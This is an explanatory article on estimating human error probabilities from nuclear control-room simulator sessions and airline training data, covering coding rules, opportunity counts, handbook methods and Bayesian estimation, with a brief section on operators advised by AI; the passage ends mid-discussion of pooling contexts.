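# Estimating human error probabilities from simulator and training data, and reusing them for operators advised by AI

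## What a human error probability is and where the numbers come from

A human error probability (HEP) is the chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task. Safety analysts in nuclear power and aviation estimate HEPs through human reliability analysis (HRA), the work of identifying possible errors and estimating how likely they are. The results go into a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines human errors with failures of equipment, such as pumps and valves, to estimate how often an accident would occur.

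A typical task comes from the control room of a pressurized-water reactor. The reactor has shut down, but its fuel still gives off heat, and the plant has lost the feedwater that normally carries this heat away through the steam generators. The crew can cool the fuel by "feed and bleed", which means pumping fresh water into the reactor and letting hot water out through relief valves. Suppose they have thirty minutes to start before the fuel begins to overheat. The HEP for this task is the probability that they don't start in time.

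### Errors, opportunities and human failure events

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines probability in its 2013 glossary of risk terms as the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it could have happened. In HRA, the denominator is the number of opportunities, meaning occasions on which somebody had to do the task and could have done it wrongly. Two failures in 100 opportunities therefore give an estimated HEP of 0.02. This is a probability per opportunity, though people often confuse it with a rate per year.

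In the risk model, the crew's failure is a single human failure event, "crew does not start feed and bleed in time". To avoid it, the crew has to notice that the steam generators are running dry, move to the right procedure, give up on restoring feedwater, open the valves and start the pumps. An analyst can estimate one HEP for the whole sequence or a separate one for each step. Boring (2012) notes in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* that the field has no agreed standard for how finely to divide a task, which makes it hard to compare the results of different methods.

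Alan Swain, the psychologist who founded the field, divided errors into two kinds. In an error of omission, the operator leaves out a required action, such as opening the relief valves. In an error of commission, the operator performs an action incorrectly or takes one that nobody asked for. *A Framework of HRA Data Collection in Nuclear Power Plants* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2016) divides errors of commission into acting on the wrong object, moving an object in the wrong direction, setting the wrong quantity, acting too early or too late, and acting without authorization. Omissions are easier to study because the procedure lists every step a crew could skip, but there is no list of everything a crew might do instead.

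Many errors do no harm because somebody catches them. If one operator forgets a valve and a colleague notices four minutes later, the crew has made an error but the human failure event has not happened. The chance that nobody notices and corrects the error in time is the recovery failure probability. If crews make the initial error on 4 occasions in 100 and fail to correct half of those errors, the probability of the human failure event is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. (Risk analysts also use "recovery" for restoring a lost plant function by some other route, as feed and bleed itself does. Here the word refers to errors.)

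An HEP also depends on the situation. Time pressure, workload, training and the layout of the controls all raise or lower it. These are called performance influencing factors, or performance shaping factors in older writing. The plant's equipment matters too. The NRC explains that at some plants the pumps can inject water against full reactor pressure, while at others operators must first open the relief valves to lower the pressure. The task has the same name at both kinds of plant, but at the second kind it also depends on opening the valves promptly.

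### How the probability enters a risk assessment

An event tree starts with something going wrong at the plant and branches on whether each response succeeds or fails. Engineers supply the probability that a pump fails, and the probability that a crew fails comes from HRA. The tree for the feed-and-bleed example has two branches if the crew's response is the only one included. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the plant loses its feedwater once in 1,000 years of operation and the HEP is 0.02.

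| Does the crew start feed and bleed in time? | Probability | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.98 | Fuel stays cool | 0.00098 |
| No | 0.02 | Core damage | 0.00002 |

The lower branch amounts to one core damage accident in 50,000 years of operation. If an analyst sets the HEP at 0.2 instead, the estimate becomes one in 5,000 years, with no change to the plant. A real tree includes more questions, such as whether the equipment works. If the pumps or valves fail on one demand in 100, the core can be damaged even when the crew acts in time. This path adds 0.001 × 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.00001 accidents per year, half as much as the crew's failures add.

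Published risk assessments give human error a similar weight. *Review of Findings for Human Error Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* cites a survey of assessments for pressurized-water reactors in which the step of starting feed and bleed accounted for 1 to 10 percent of the estimated core damage frequency, with an average of 4 percent. In some cases, a single human action figured in as much as 40 percent. These percentages are model outputs, so any mistake in the HEPs used as inputs affects them too.

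### Why good numbers are hard to get

According to Boring, HEPs range from about 1 in 100,000 for very reliable actions to 1 for certain failure, and skilled actions ordinarily fall between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Measuring probabilities this small requires many observations. If the true HEP is 1 in 1,000, an observer who watches 1,000 opportunities for error will see one error on average, but has a better than one-in-three chance of seeing none.

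Jung and colleagues analyzed 85 sessions recorded on Korean training simulators and had plenty of data on tasks that crews almost never fail, but little on a task that they failed about half the time. Operators had 2,223 opportunities to check an alarm or an indicator, and they skipped two checks and did none incorrectly. They had only 13 opportunities to diagnose a fault without explicit guidance from a procedure, and they erred on six of them.

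Real emergencies are too rare to supply enough data. Analysts also can't simply borrow from ordinary psychology experiments. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, tend to measure workload or awareness of the situation, and Boring notes that such measures often do not translate into error counts. HRA is partly to blame. Julius Persensky, who led human factors research at the NRC, complained that HRA had never specified which values it needed and under what conditions.

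Context also makes sessions hard to compare, because crews can reach the same safe outcome by many different paths. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) describes one remedy from the NRC's own experiments, in which a member of the research team plays the senior operator. This keeps the sessions close to the same course, but the crew is no longer an ordinary crew.

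In the 1980s the NRC listed four ways to obtain an HEP: structured expert judgment, data from training simulators, models of human performance, and reports from operating plants. The field has largely relied on expert judgment while trying to build up simulator data.

### Handbook values

Swain presented the first formal method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), at a symposium in 1962. Swain was working at Sandia Laboratories, where the problem was assembling nuclear weapons reliably, and colleagues there collected error data in a "human error rate bank". By 1975 Swain had applied THERP to power reactors for the NRC's Reactor Safety Study, and the method reached its final form in a 1983 handbook.

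An analyst using THERP breaks the task into small elements, such as reading a meter or turning a switch, and looks up a nominal HEP for each in the handbook's tables. The analyst then adjusts these values for performance influencing factors, and then for dependence, meaning that somebody who has just failed at one element is more likely to fail at the next. Finally, the analyst lays the elements out in a tree, adds the chances of recovery, and sums the probabilities of the paths that end in failure.

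The tables are the weak point. The draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) describes its probabilities as "derived from related performance measures and experience". Swain and Guttmann drew on power plants, simulators, process industries, military data, laboratory tasks and expert opinion, among other sources, and headed that part of the book "An Interim Human Performance Data Bank". They thought the values adequate for comparing designs and procedures within one plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. Many later users have used them for more than that. Swain was disappointed that the research to replace them never came, and told Boring that "I was not Moses coming down from a mountain with these tables".

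THERP is old, but Jung and colleagues wrote in 2016 that analysts still used or consulted its values whatever method they were applying, because they had nothing with a sounder technical basis.

The other handbook method that matters here is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the British ergonomist Jerry Williams proposed in 1985. HEART works with whole tasks. The analyst assigns the task to one of nine generic types, each with a nominal HEP, and then picks from 38 "error producing conditions", HEART's name for performance influencing factors. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of the full effect applies:

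adjusted HEP = nominal HEP × [(maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

Shifting a system to a new state by following a procedure, with some checking, has a nominal HEP of 0.003. Shortage of time can multiply this probability by up to 11. An analyst who judges that half of this effect applies gets 0.003 × 6 = 0.018, while one who judges that a fifth applies gets 0.003 × 3 = 0.009. The formula doesn't determine which proportion is right, so the result still depends on expert judgment even if the multiplier is sound.

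HEART is also still used in rail, health care, offshore engineering and nuclear power. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked its multipliers against some 25,000 papers and other sources, though only 180 papers met their criteria. They left 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, revised six, and added two, for distraction and time of day. The unchanged multipliers were not necessarily confirmed, because the 32 include conditions on which they found no new evidence in either direction.

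In the 1980s the NRC evaluated two ways to collect expert judgments of HEPs. In direct estimation, an expert writes down a probability. In paired comparison, the expert only says which of two tasks is more likely to go wrong, and the analyst builds a scale from many such answers. People find paired comparison easier, but the scale gives only the order of the tasks and the relative distances between them until the analyst calibrates it against tasks whose HEPs are already known.

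### Simulator measurements

Simulators let researchers count errors instead of guessing at them. *Simulator data on human error probabilities*, a 1981 conference paper from Sandia, describes an early attempt. The Sandia team used computer tapes from earlier studies, which recorded every control that operators moved during simulated accidents. They searched the tapes for errors of omission and commission and calculated HEPs for the task elements in Swain's handbook. They called their work the only practical experimental source of such data so far. Tapes of this kind cannot show that an operator misread a gauge or misunderstood the accident if the operator then touched nothing, because there is no movement to record.

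Around 1990 the Electric Power Research Institute, the research body of the US utilities, studied response times instead. In its Operator Reliability Experiments, researchers timed crews on training simulators to test a formula for the probability that a crew has not yet responded after a given time. Early results only partly supported the formula's hypotheses, and a revised version followed. *Advances in human reliability analysis methodology part II* describes software that grew out of the project and collected simulator data automatically. The experiments are over, but the revised timing method is still used in the HRA Calculator, a program that US analysts use for risk assessments.

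Neither effort gave the field a shared set of data. Jung and colleagues complain that most organizations built their databases for internal use and did not publish the raw observations or how they derived an HEP from them. Outsiders therefore could not check the final number. In 2009 the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, held a workshop in Budapest as part of a push to exchange such data, and published the proceedings as *Simulator Studies for HRA Purposes*.

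The large current collections are SACADA, which the NRC developed to record US training sessions, and the Korean HuREX data. The NRC has also released a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, for estimating an HEP from a task and its context.

Most of these data come from full-scope simulators, which are replicas of a control room driven by a model of the whole plant, with licensed crews at the panels. Sessions on them are expensive, and crews have little time to spare from training. A simplified simulator is a reduced model of a plant, often run by one person, who may be a student. It yields far more opportunities for the same money, but the participants are not operators and their tasks differ somewhat from the real job. The NRC's test facility has used both types. Watkins and colleagues report that its early experiments relied on novices, and that a later one put formerly licensed operators on a full-scope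 simulator to see whether the findings held.

This has reduced the dependence on expert judgment but not ended it. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, still list scarce data and reliance on experts among the field's main obstacles.

### Operators with an AI adviser

The same review describes AI systems that guide operators in real time. Here, an AI advisory system is software that offers an operator a diagnosis, warning or recommended action for a defined task but leaves the decision to the operator. The older estimates come from people who had to diagnose the problem themselves. An operator with an AI adviser must also judge whether the advice is right, and can fail by following bad advice, an error that was not possible in the original sessions. An analyst also cannot assume that the new HEP is lower, because Watkins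 and colleagues found that more automation in a simulated control room sped up responses on some tasks but not others, and did not consistently reduce workload.

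## Counting errors and opportunities in simulator sessions

A training session on a full-scope simulator produces video of the crew, a log of the controls they moved and an instructor's notes. Before dividing errors by opportunities, analysts have to choose the scenarios, decide how much work counts as one task and what counts as an error, record the circumstances, and check that a second person would code the session the same way. Different choices at any step produce different HEPs from the same recordings.

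The two large nuclear collections differ on almost every one of these choices. Training departments at nuclear plants use the SACADA software (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application) in their ordinary work, and plant staff enter the results. In HuREX (Human Reliability data Extraction), a project of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), outside analysts review the recordings after the session.

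### Choosing the sessions

Before SACADA, the NRC tried to learn from real incidents. Coders for its Human Event Repository and Analysis system (HERA) reread incident reports and documented what each person had done. *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates* (Chang and Franklin, 2018) reports that they coded about one event a month and had finished only about 20 when the NRC stopped in 2011. The main problem was that the NRC had picked these events because people had made significant mistakes in them, so HERA could not show how often other crews did the same task correctly in the same conditions.

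Simulator sessions let analysts count both errors and opportunities for error. In *Capturing Control Room Simulator Data With the HERA Database*, Boring, Whaley and colleagues (2007) proposed coding simulator runs because plants do not file reports on routine successes. They also warned that ordinary training logs are not enough, because the logs usually leave out which conditions the instructor varied and whether the crew succeeded.

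At a workshop in 2010, the NRC considered collecting data from its own licensing exams, but it could not influence what examiners recorded and would have to wait until each exam was over. Training sessions looked better, but utilities seemed unlikely to share the results. Then the manager of one plant, which *The SACADA database for human reliability and human performance* identifies as the South Texas Project, offered to cooperate. No NRC rule required plants to supply such data, so the SACADA software had to be useful to the plant's own trainers. It helps them write scenarios, run the debriefing and report to managers, and it produces data for HRA as a by-product.

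KAERI obtained recordings of regular training with licensed crews. The newer recordings come from a simulator of the APR-1400, a Korean reactor whose operators work at computer screens instead of panels of switches. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) reports 165 of these sessions from 2017 to 2019, though an earlier account of the project gives 168. The sessions covered 20 scenarios, each run between five and twelve times. Eight scenarios were malfunctions, such as a leaking steam generator tube, and twelve were emergencies.

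Both collections therefore depend on the plants' training priorities. Only ten of the 165 Korean sessions cover total loss of feedwater, the accident in the feed-and-bleed example. That is far too few to measure a small HEP for the whole response, so both teams count smaller pieces of work.

### Choosing the unit of work

In a steam generator tube rupture, radioactive reactor water leaks into the steam system. Boring and colleagues divide the crew's response into six tasks: identify the rupture, isolate the damaged steam generator, cool the reactor, lower its pressure, stop the emergency injection of water, and balance the pressures. They imagine a study with ten crews in which one crew is too slow to lower the pressure and another at first fails to stop the injection. That makes two errors in 60 opportunities, an average of 0.033 per task. If an analyst instead divided each task into five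 steps, the same sessions would contain 300 opportunities. The same two errors would then average 0.007 per step, so an HEP is only meaningful together with the unit that the analyst counted.

The unit in SACADA is the training objective element, an expected response that trainers write into the scenario. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) lists 14 elements for a tube rupture with a relief valve stuck open. "Identify the ruptured SG" (steam generator) is one element. Completing that generator's isolation is also one element, though it takes four separate adjustments to valves and settings. An element can cover a single instruction, a whole procedure step or several steps. Trainers change the elements to suit the time available and the points they want to teach, so two scenarios with the same malfunction can have different elements.

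HuREX analysts use the primitive task as their unit, and they identify primitive tasks from the text of the procedure. An instruction such as "If pump E has stopped, start pump F" contains four: the supervisor tells an operator to check pump E, the operator checks it, the supervisor orders the start of pump F, and the operator starts it. Primitive tasks fall into 22 types in five groups. Four groups cover gathering information, interpreting the situation, planning and directing the response, and carrying it out, and the fifth covers manipulations that no procedure called for.

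Counting each primitive task as a data point produces a large dataset. Kim (2020), in *Considerations for generating meaningful HRA data*, reports 44,585 data points from the digital control room, or about 265 per session. Sessions last 30 to 40 minutes, so a crew completes a primitive task every seven to nine seconds on average.

Small units give large denominators and show exactly what went wrong, and written rules for identifying them leave analysts less room to disagree. Trainers' elements are closer to the events in a risk model, but two analysts can easily break the same event into different elements. Many small units don't matter, however. Kim saw operators make some errors in detailed tasks that had no effect on the larger task, and others that the crew later corrected. If an analyst adds up the HEPs of all the primitive tasks in an accident response without allowing for such errors,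 the total will be too high.

### Deciding what counts as an error

In SACADA, plant staff mark each element as satisfactory or unsatisfactory after the session, judging the crew against what the trainers expected. These expectations can be stricter than the risk model's success criteria. For example, one element of the tube rupture scenario requires the crew to lower the reactor's pressure before a valve on the steam generator opens or the generator's water level goes off the scale, which gives them about nine minutes. A crew that misses this deadline fails the element, even though the fuel may never be in danger. Chang and Franklin therefore say that analysts must adjust for the difference in success criteria, among other things, before using SACADA data in a risk assessment.

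HuREX analysts sort recorded behavior into three categories. Successful behavior meets every requirement. An unsafe-act candidate is any action that departs from the procedures or the plant's accepted practices. An unsafe act is behavior that could harm the plant's safety, directly or indirectly.

Only unsafe acts count as errors, and everything else counts as a success. Under Kim's working test, an act is unsafe if the operator departed from the procedure and the departure led to a bad consequence, such as operating equipment inappropriately, moving to the wrong procedure or misinforming an organization outside the control room. If an operator carries out two harmless checks in reverse order, that is a candidate, and both checks enter the database as successes. Closing the wrong valve is an unsafe act.

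The rule keeps trivial departures from inflating the HEP, but it makes coding harder. Analysts need to understand the plant well enough to trace consequences, and KAERI regularly interviewed operators and instructors to help with this. The same slip can also count as an error in one scenario but not another, because its consequences depend on the state of the plant.

### Counting the opportunities

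Opportunities in SACADA are easy to count once the unit of counting is fixed, since each element that a crew runs is one data point. HuREX analysts follow the crew's path through the procedures and count every primitive task on it. Park and colleagues publish the totals, and this table shows some of the rows for the digital control room.

| Primitive task | Opportunities | Omitted | Done wrongly |
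|---|---|---|---|
| Check the state of an indicator | 9,572 | 0 | 19 |
| Compare parameters | 6,930 | 0 | 1 |
| Operate a simple control, such as a valve that is open or closed | 2,762 | 34 | 3 |
| Control equipment continuously as the plant responds | 556 | 20 | 9 |
| Identify the overall state of the plant | 197 | 0 | 1 |
| Diagnose a fault | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Predict how the plant will develop | 4 | 0 | 0 |

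Data on diagnosis are still scarce, as they were when Jung and colleagues studied the older Korean control rooms. There are nearly 800 times as many opportunities to check an indicator as to diagnose a fault, and twelve diagnoses without an error are too few to show that crews diagnose well.

In the "omitted" column, the analysts recorded zero for all eight types of information gathering, out of 22,792 opportunities in total. Perhaps the computerized procedures in the new control room make it hard to skip a check. But under the coding rule, a skipped check that changes nothing is only an unsafe-act candidate, so some omissions may have been left out of the count. We can't tell from the totals which explanation is right.

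Unrequested actions, such as closing a valve for no reason, have no natural denominator because no step in the procedure marks an opportunity for them. Park and colleagues use the sum of all the other opportunities in their table, 31,962, which includes some tasks from older control rooms. This treats every task as an opportunity for an unrequested action. The convention is reasonable, but it makes an HEP for these actions look far more precise than it is, because the size of the denominator was chosen rather than observed.

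### Recording the context and checking the coders

An error count is of little use for prediction without a record of the performance influencing factors. SACADA instructors describe the context of each element before any crew has run it, usually after rehearsing the scenario themselves. They note the main type of mental work (detecting, understanding, deciding or acting) and the level of each factor. Workload, for instance, can be rated as normal, concurrent demands or multiple concurrent demands. The same description applies to every crew, and the instructors change it only if the sessions show that it was wrong for crews in general.

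Because the description comes first, nobody can label a task difficult just because a crew failed it. But the description will miss the extra workload of a crew that has fallen behind through its own earlier mistakes. The categories are also very fine, with 60,000 to 3 million possible combinations of factors depending on the type of mental work, so few data points share exactly the same context.

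HuREX analysts fill in three templates, one for the whole session, one for each task and its result, and one for the details of each unsafe act. At first they recorded the detailed context only when something went wrong. Kim explains that errors alone can't show whether a condition matters. If eight of ten errors happened under time pressure, but so did 8,000 of 10,000 successes, then time pressure made no difference to the error rate. KAERI went back and added the context of successful tasks, and each data point in the later collection has more than 50 variables. Coders can take some of these directly from the procedure, such as whether an instruction contains a confusing "or", without making any judgment about the crew.

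Manual coding introduces errors of its own. Kim recommends explicit rules, review by colleagues, and coders with as little stake in the result as possible. Outside researchers coded the digital control room sessions, met every month to review each other's work, and used software that checked the entries for mistakes. Coders can't resolve some disagreements. If an operator reports a wrong value, one coder may think the operator misread the gauge and another that the operator misspoke. Asking the operator often doesn't help, because people tend to infer a plausible cause instead of remembering the real one. HuREX coders therefore use only categories they can tell apart on video.

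SACADA does not meet Kim's first recommendation, since plant staff judge their own plant's crews. Its advantage is that new training sessions add data with little extra work, while HuREX grows only when analysts code more video. Analysts had about 7,000 SACADA data points in 2015 and about 25,000 in 2018. The analysis published by Kim and colleagues used about 18,000 from one type of reactor with a conventional control room. Kim and colleagues conclude that SACADA could suit estimates for very specific contexts once it has enough data, and that HuREX can produce estimates from a fairly small set of scenarios. For someone who needs a dependable denominator now, HuREX is the better source, because its opportunities come from the procedures and not from a trainer's choice of what to assess.

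Automation could remove some of this labor. *Symptom Identification, Modeling, and Context Observation Data Mining System* (Petkov, 2026) describes a planned system for the Kozloduy nuclear plant in Bulgaria. After each training scenario, software would select the measurements in the simulator's recordings that crossed a limit in the procedures and arrange them into a timeline of the cues that required a response. Kozloduy's simulator can already record most of this data, but staff use the function only occasionally.

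However, the planned system would feed the timeline into a model that estimates the probability of error from the context, rather than simply counting errors. The result would therefore depend on the model being right. Recordings of plant measurements also miss what the Sandia tapes missed, though Petkov suggests that eye tracking and voice recognition could later fill in some of this.

### Airline sessions

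Airlines have plenty of simulator sessions too, but they use most of the data to improve training, and the denominators, the numbers of opportunities for error, are missing. *Error Management Training* (Thomas, 2005) shows this difficulty in an airline's training in Australia. Trained observers attended 40 sessions, each with a captain, a first officer and an instructor. The airline's program took two days, the first for teaching and the second for a formal check of proficiency. The observers coded 277 errors in 656 exercises, such as an engine failure on take-off or an approach in bad weather.

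This works out at about seven errors per session, or 0.42 per exercise. Neither figure is an HEP, because an exercise contains many tasks and can produce several errors. Thomas also reports that 30.9 percent of exercises contained at least one error. That is a proportion, but it describes the airline's mix of exercises rather than any defined task.

The comparison between types of exercise shows what goes wrong without opportunities. Errors occurred in 45.1 percent of the exercises on adverse weather but in only 11.5 percent of rejected take-offs. It would be natural to conclude that pilots are less reliable in bad weather. But a rejected take-off is over in less than a minute, and flying through bad weather takes much longer. If every action has the same probability of error *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* actions is

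1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.012, an exercise of 10 actions would contain an error about 11 percent of the time, and an exercise of 49 actions about 45 percent of the time. Exercise length alone could explain the entire difference. Bad weather may well make errors more likely, but we can't tell from these figures.

The same goes for particular kinds of error. About 26 of the 277 errors involved callouts, the standard phrases that pilots say aloud at set points in a flight. If a session required 30 callouts, the crews had 1,200 opportunities for error and the HEP was about 0.02. If it required 100, the HEP was below 0.007. To estimate the HEP, someone would have to count the callouts that the sessions required.

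Pilots would also look worse than nuclear operators, even if they were equally skilled, because Thomas defines errors more broadly than HuREX does. Thomas counts any action or omission that departs from what the crew, the airline or the regulations intended, which is similar to the Korean category of unsafe-act candidates. Every checklist error in the study was inconsequential, so HuREX coders might have recorded many of them as successes.

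Thomas borrowed the coding scheme from the Line Operations Safety Audit, in which trained observers watch crews on ordinary flights rather than in the artificial setting of a simulator. Thomas reports that these observers have recorded averages of between one and five errors per flight. But a flight, like a training session, is not a single opportunity for error. To get an HEP, the observers would have to pick a task, such as entering a new altitude into the autopilot, and record every time a crew did it, correctly or not.

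A newer approach, evidence-based training, moves even further from counting. Instructors assess pilots on nine competencies, which include workload management, communication, and problem solving and decision making. *Competency-Based Training and Assessment (CBTA) Expansion within the Aviation System*, a white paper from the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), gives the European regulator's definition, in which the aim is to assess a pilot's overall capability rather than "measuring the performance in individual events or maneuvers". That may be a better way to train pilots, but it leaves out the information needed to estimate an HEP. A poor grade for workload management might reflect one serious lapse or ten small ones, and it doesn't show how many times the pilot managed the workload well.

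The curriculum's topics, and how often crews practice them, are based on IATA's *Data Report for Evidence-Based Training* (2021), which draws on accident and incident reports, safety databases and a survey of pilots. The new data, from 2010 to 2020, largely confirmed the existing priorities but led to some changes, such as in how often pilots of the newest jets should practice windshear, a sudden change in the wind. How often a problem appears in accident reports is useful for setting these priorities, but it is not the probability that a crew will mishandle the problem, because the reports leave out the flights on which crews handled it well. An airline that wanted HEPs could keep the grades and also have instructors or software count errors and opportunities on a few defined tasks.

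### How the counts go wrong

Even with a good coding scheme, error counts from training sessions can mislead because instructors step in to teach. On the teaching day of the Australian program, instructors pointed out 30.5 percent of all errors to the crew, compared with 9.4 percent on the day of the proficiency check. Sometimes they froze the simulator, discussed the error and had the crew repeat the exercise. Unless the coder notes who spoke first, an error that the instructor pointed out looks like one that the crew caught themselves. The repeated exercise looks like a fresh opportunity for error, although the crew has just heard what to do.

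Instructors can also help crews before an exercise. They briefed crews on 69.5 percent of the standard exercises on the first day and 80.3 percent on the second, and some of these briefings covered the usual traps. An analyst who suspects prompting can compare teaching days with checking days. If crews seem much better at correcting errors on teaching days, the instructor's help probably explains part of the difference.

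Crews in a simulator also expect something to fail. In the Australian sessions, the pilots noticed 97.6 percent of the problems within a minute, and only 0.2 percent went unnoticed by both. Thomas reports that crews miss up to about 10 percent on ordinary flights. Expectation is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because an engine failure is harder to overlook than most problems on a routine flight. Still, an HEP for noticing a fault will probably be too low if it comes from people who were expecting one, and very fast detection with almost no misses is a warning sign of this bias.

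Some errors never reach the database. According to the observers, both the crew and the instructor missed 31.4 percent of errors in the Australian sessions. Instructors acknowledged 76.6 percent of errors on the first day and 64.4 percent on the second, so an airline that relied on their reports would have missed about a quarter of the errors on the first day and more than a third on the second. Crews failed to notice about 77 percent of errors in callouts but only 17 percent of those in handling the aircraft, so a database of noticed errors would make callouts look much more reliable than they are. These figures may not hold in a nuclear control room, but SACADA may also miss errors because its entries come from the people who run the training. A second coder could check for missing errors by coding a sample of recordings and comparing the results with the staff's entries.

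Other distortions make crews look worse. Kim noticed that operators in training were somewhat careless with minor tasks that did not directly affect plant safety. In a real accident, they might take these tasks more seriously, or they might skip them to save time. If errors cluster in these tasks, an analyst should hesitate to apply the resulting error rate to more important tasks. Korean sessions also end after 30 to 40 minutes, so the recordings cannot show a colleague discovering an error an hour later, as might happen in a long accident.

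Trainers also choose scenarios for their teaching value, not for how often they occur. Four of the 20 Korean scenarios are tube ruptures and six are losses of coolant through a leak or break. Several include an extra failure, such as the loss of the computerized procedures. An average over all sessions weights each situation by how often it was used in training. In the Australian data, errors occurred in 45.1 percent of adverse weather exercises and 3.8 percent of passenger evacuations. A program with three weather exercises for every evacuation would have errors in 35 percent of its exercises, and one with the opposite mix would have errors in 14 percent, even if the same pilots flew both. An analyst can correct for the mix if the database records the scenario for every error and every success.

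## Turning counts into probabilities

Dividing errors by opportunities gives a good estimate of an HEP when there are plenty of both. In the Korean digital control room, operators made 19 errors in 9,572 checks of an indicator, which gives an HEP of 0.002, and one error more or less would hardly change it. But crews made no errors in 12 diagnoses, so the same division gives an HEP of zero.

An error probability of zero can't be right, even when crews make no errors in 12 diagnoses. If they misdiagnosed one fault in ten, they would still complete 12 diagnoses without an error 28 percent of the time (0.9¹² = 0.28). At one in five, they would do so 7 percent of the time. An analyst who enters zero in a risk model also removes the failure branch from the event tree.

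### The Jeffreys update

Analysts usually handle this with Bayesian updating. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the HEP before anyone looks at the data. Combining the prior with the counts gives a posterior distribution. The convenient prior for error counts is a beta distribution, whose density at an HEP of *p* is proportional to

*p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹

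The numbers *a* and *b* set the shape of the beta distribution for the error probability *p*. If the opportunities are independent, the probability of *x* errors in *n* opportunities is proportional to *p*ˣ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˣ. Multiplying the beta distribution by this expression gives another beta distribution, with *a* + *x* in place of *a* and *b* + *n* − *x* in place of *b*. In effect, the analyst starts the count with *a* errors and *b* successes.

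Kim reports that HuREX analysts use the Jeffreys prior, which sets both *a* and *b* to 0.5. It is a standard choice for analysts who don't want to build in an opinion about the HEP, and it adds half an error and half a success to the data. The mean of the posterior is then

(*x* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

One error in 1,387 alarm checks gives a mean error probability of 1.5/1,388, or about 0.0011. No errors in 12 diagnoses gives 0.5/13, or about 0.038. Park and colleagues publish these means with intervals that contain 90 percent of the posterior probability.

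| Primitive task | Errors / opportunities | Simple division | Posterior mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check an alarm | 1 / 1,387 | 0.0007 | 0.0011 | 0.00013 to 0.0028 |
| Check the state of an indicator | 19 / 9,572 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0013 to 0.0029 |
| Identify the overall state of the plant | 1 / 197 | 0.0051 | 0.0076 | 0.0009 to 0.020 |
| Diagnose a fault | 0 / 12 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.00016 to 0.145 |
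| Predict how the plant will develop | 0 / 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.0005 to 0.36 |

The interval for diagnosis runs from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 7, so the mean of 0.038 is not very informative. The estimated error probability for prediction is more than twice as high only because crews had four opportunities to predict and 12 to diagnose.

With so few data, the choice of prior strongly affects the estimate. A uniform prior, which treats every HEP from 0 to 1 as equally likely, sets *a* and *b* to 1 and gives a mean of 1/14, or 0.071, for diagnosis. That is nearly double the Jeffreys result. *A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability* (Greco, Podofillini and Dang, 2020) describes a harsher adjustment in one analysis of HuREX data, where the analysts added a fictitious error to any task that had none. For a task with 30 clean opportunities, this raises the Jeffreys mean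 from 0.016 to 0.048. The analysts meant to be cautious, but the extra error raises the estimates most for the tasks with the fewest observations, whether or not they are difficult.

The interval is also calculated as if the denominator were known, but for unrequested actions the denominator was only a convention. Park and colleagues get a mean of 0.000016 and an upper limit of 0.00006 for these actions.

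### What a clean record can show

Sometimes an analyst needs a ceiling on the HEP instead of an estimate. After *n* opportunities without an error, the 95 percent ceiling is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* illustrates the rule with a contrast agent, which makes organs visible in medical scans. If none of 167 patients has a serious reaction, we can be 95 percent confident that the risk is at most 3/167, or 1.8 percent.

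By this rule, it takes about 300 error-free trials to show that an HEP is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent. If there is a single error, the 1 percent limit requires about 470 trials. For the 12 Korean diagnoses, the exact upper limit is 0.22. This is higher than the 0.145 in the table because the Jeffreys prior favours very small values when there are no errors.

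The Korean project observed those 12 diagnoses in 165 sessions over three years. At that rate, observing 300 would take 75 years, and all of them would have to be correct to confirm a diagnosis HEP of 0.01. Simulator data can confirm that crews rarely misread indicators, but they can't confirm that diagnosis HEP on any useful timescale unless many plants pool their sessions or researchers run scenarios that require more diagnoses.

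A ceiling is also a poor number to use in a risk assessment. In a simple event tree, accident frequency is proportional to the HEP, so the mean HEP gives the mean frequency. An analyst who entered the 95 percent ceiling for each of 20 tasks would overstate the total risk by assuming that all 20 HEPs were near the highest values consistent with the data.

### Pooling similar situations

A risk assessment needs the human error probability for a task in a particular context, such as a decision under a heavy workload with little time. SACADA has 60,000 to 3 million possible contexts for each type of mental work. Nelson, Grantom and Quintanar-Gago (2018), in *Methodology for Supporting the Determination of Human Error Probabilities*, counted how many of these had come up in training. They left out about half of the 25,784 data points because nobody had recorded the type of mental work. The rest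 covered 139 contexts for monitoring, 222 for diagnosis and planning, 144 for operating controls and 43 for communication.

Nearly all possible contexts therefore have no data, and the rest have little. The 2,771 monitoring trials average 20 per context with data, and crews performed unsatisfactorily in 0.58 percent of them, so the expected number of errors in a typical context is about 0.1.

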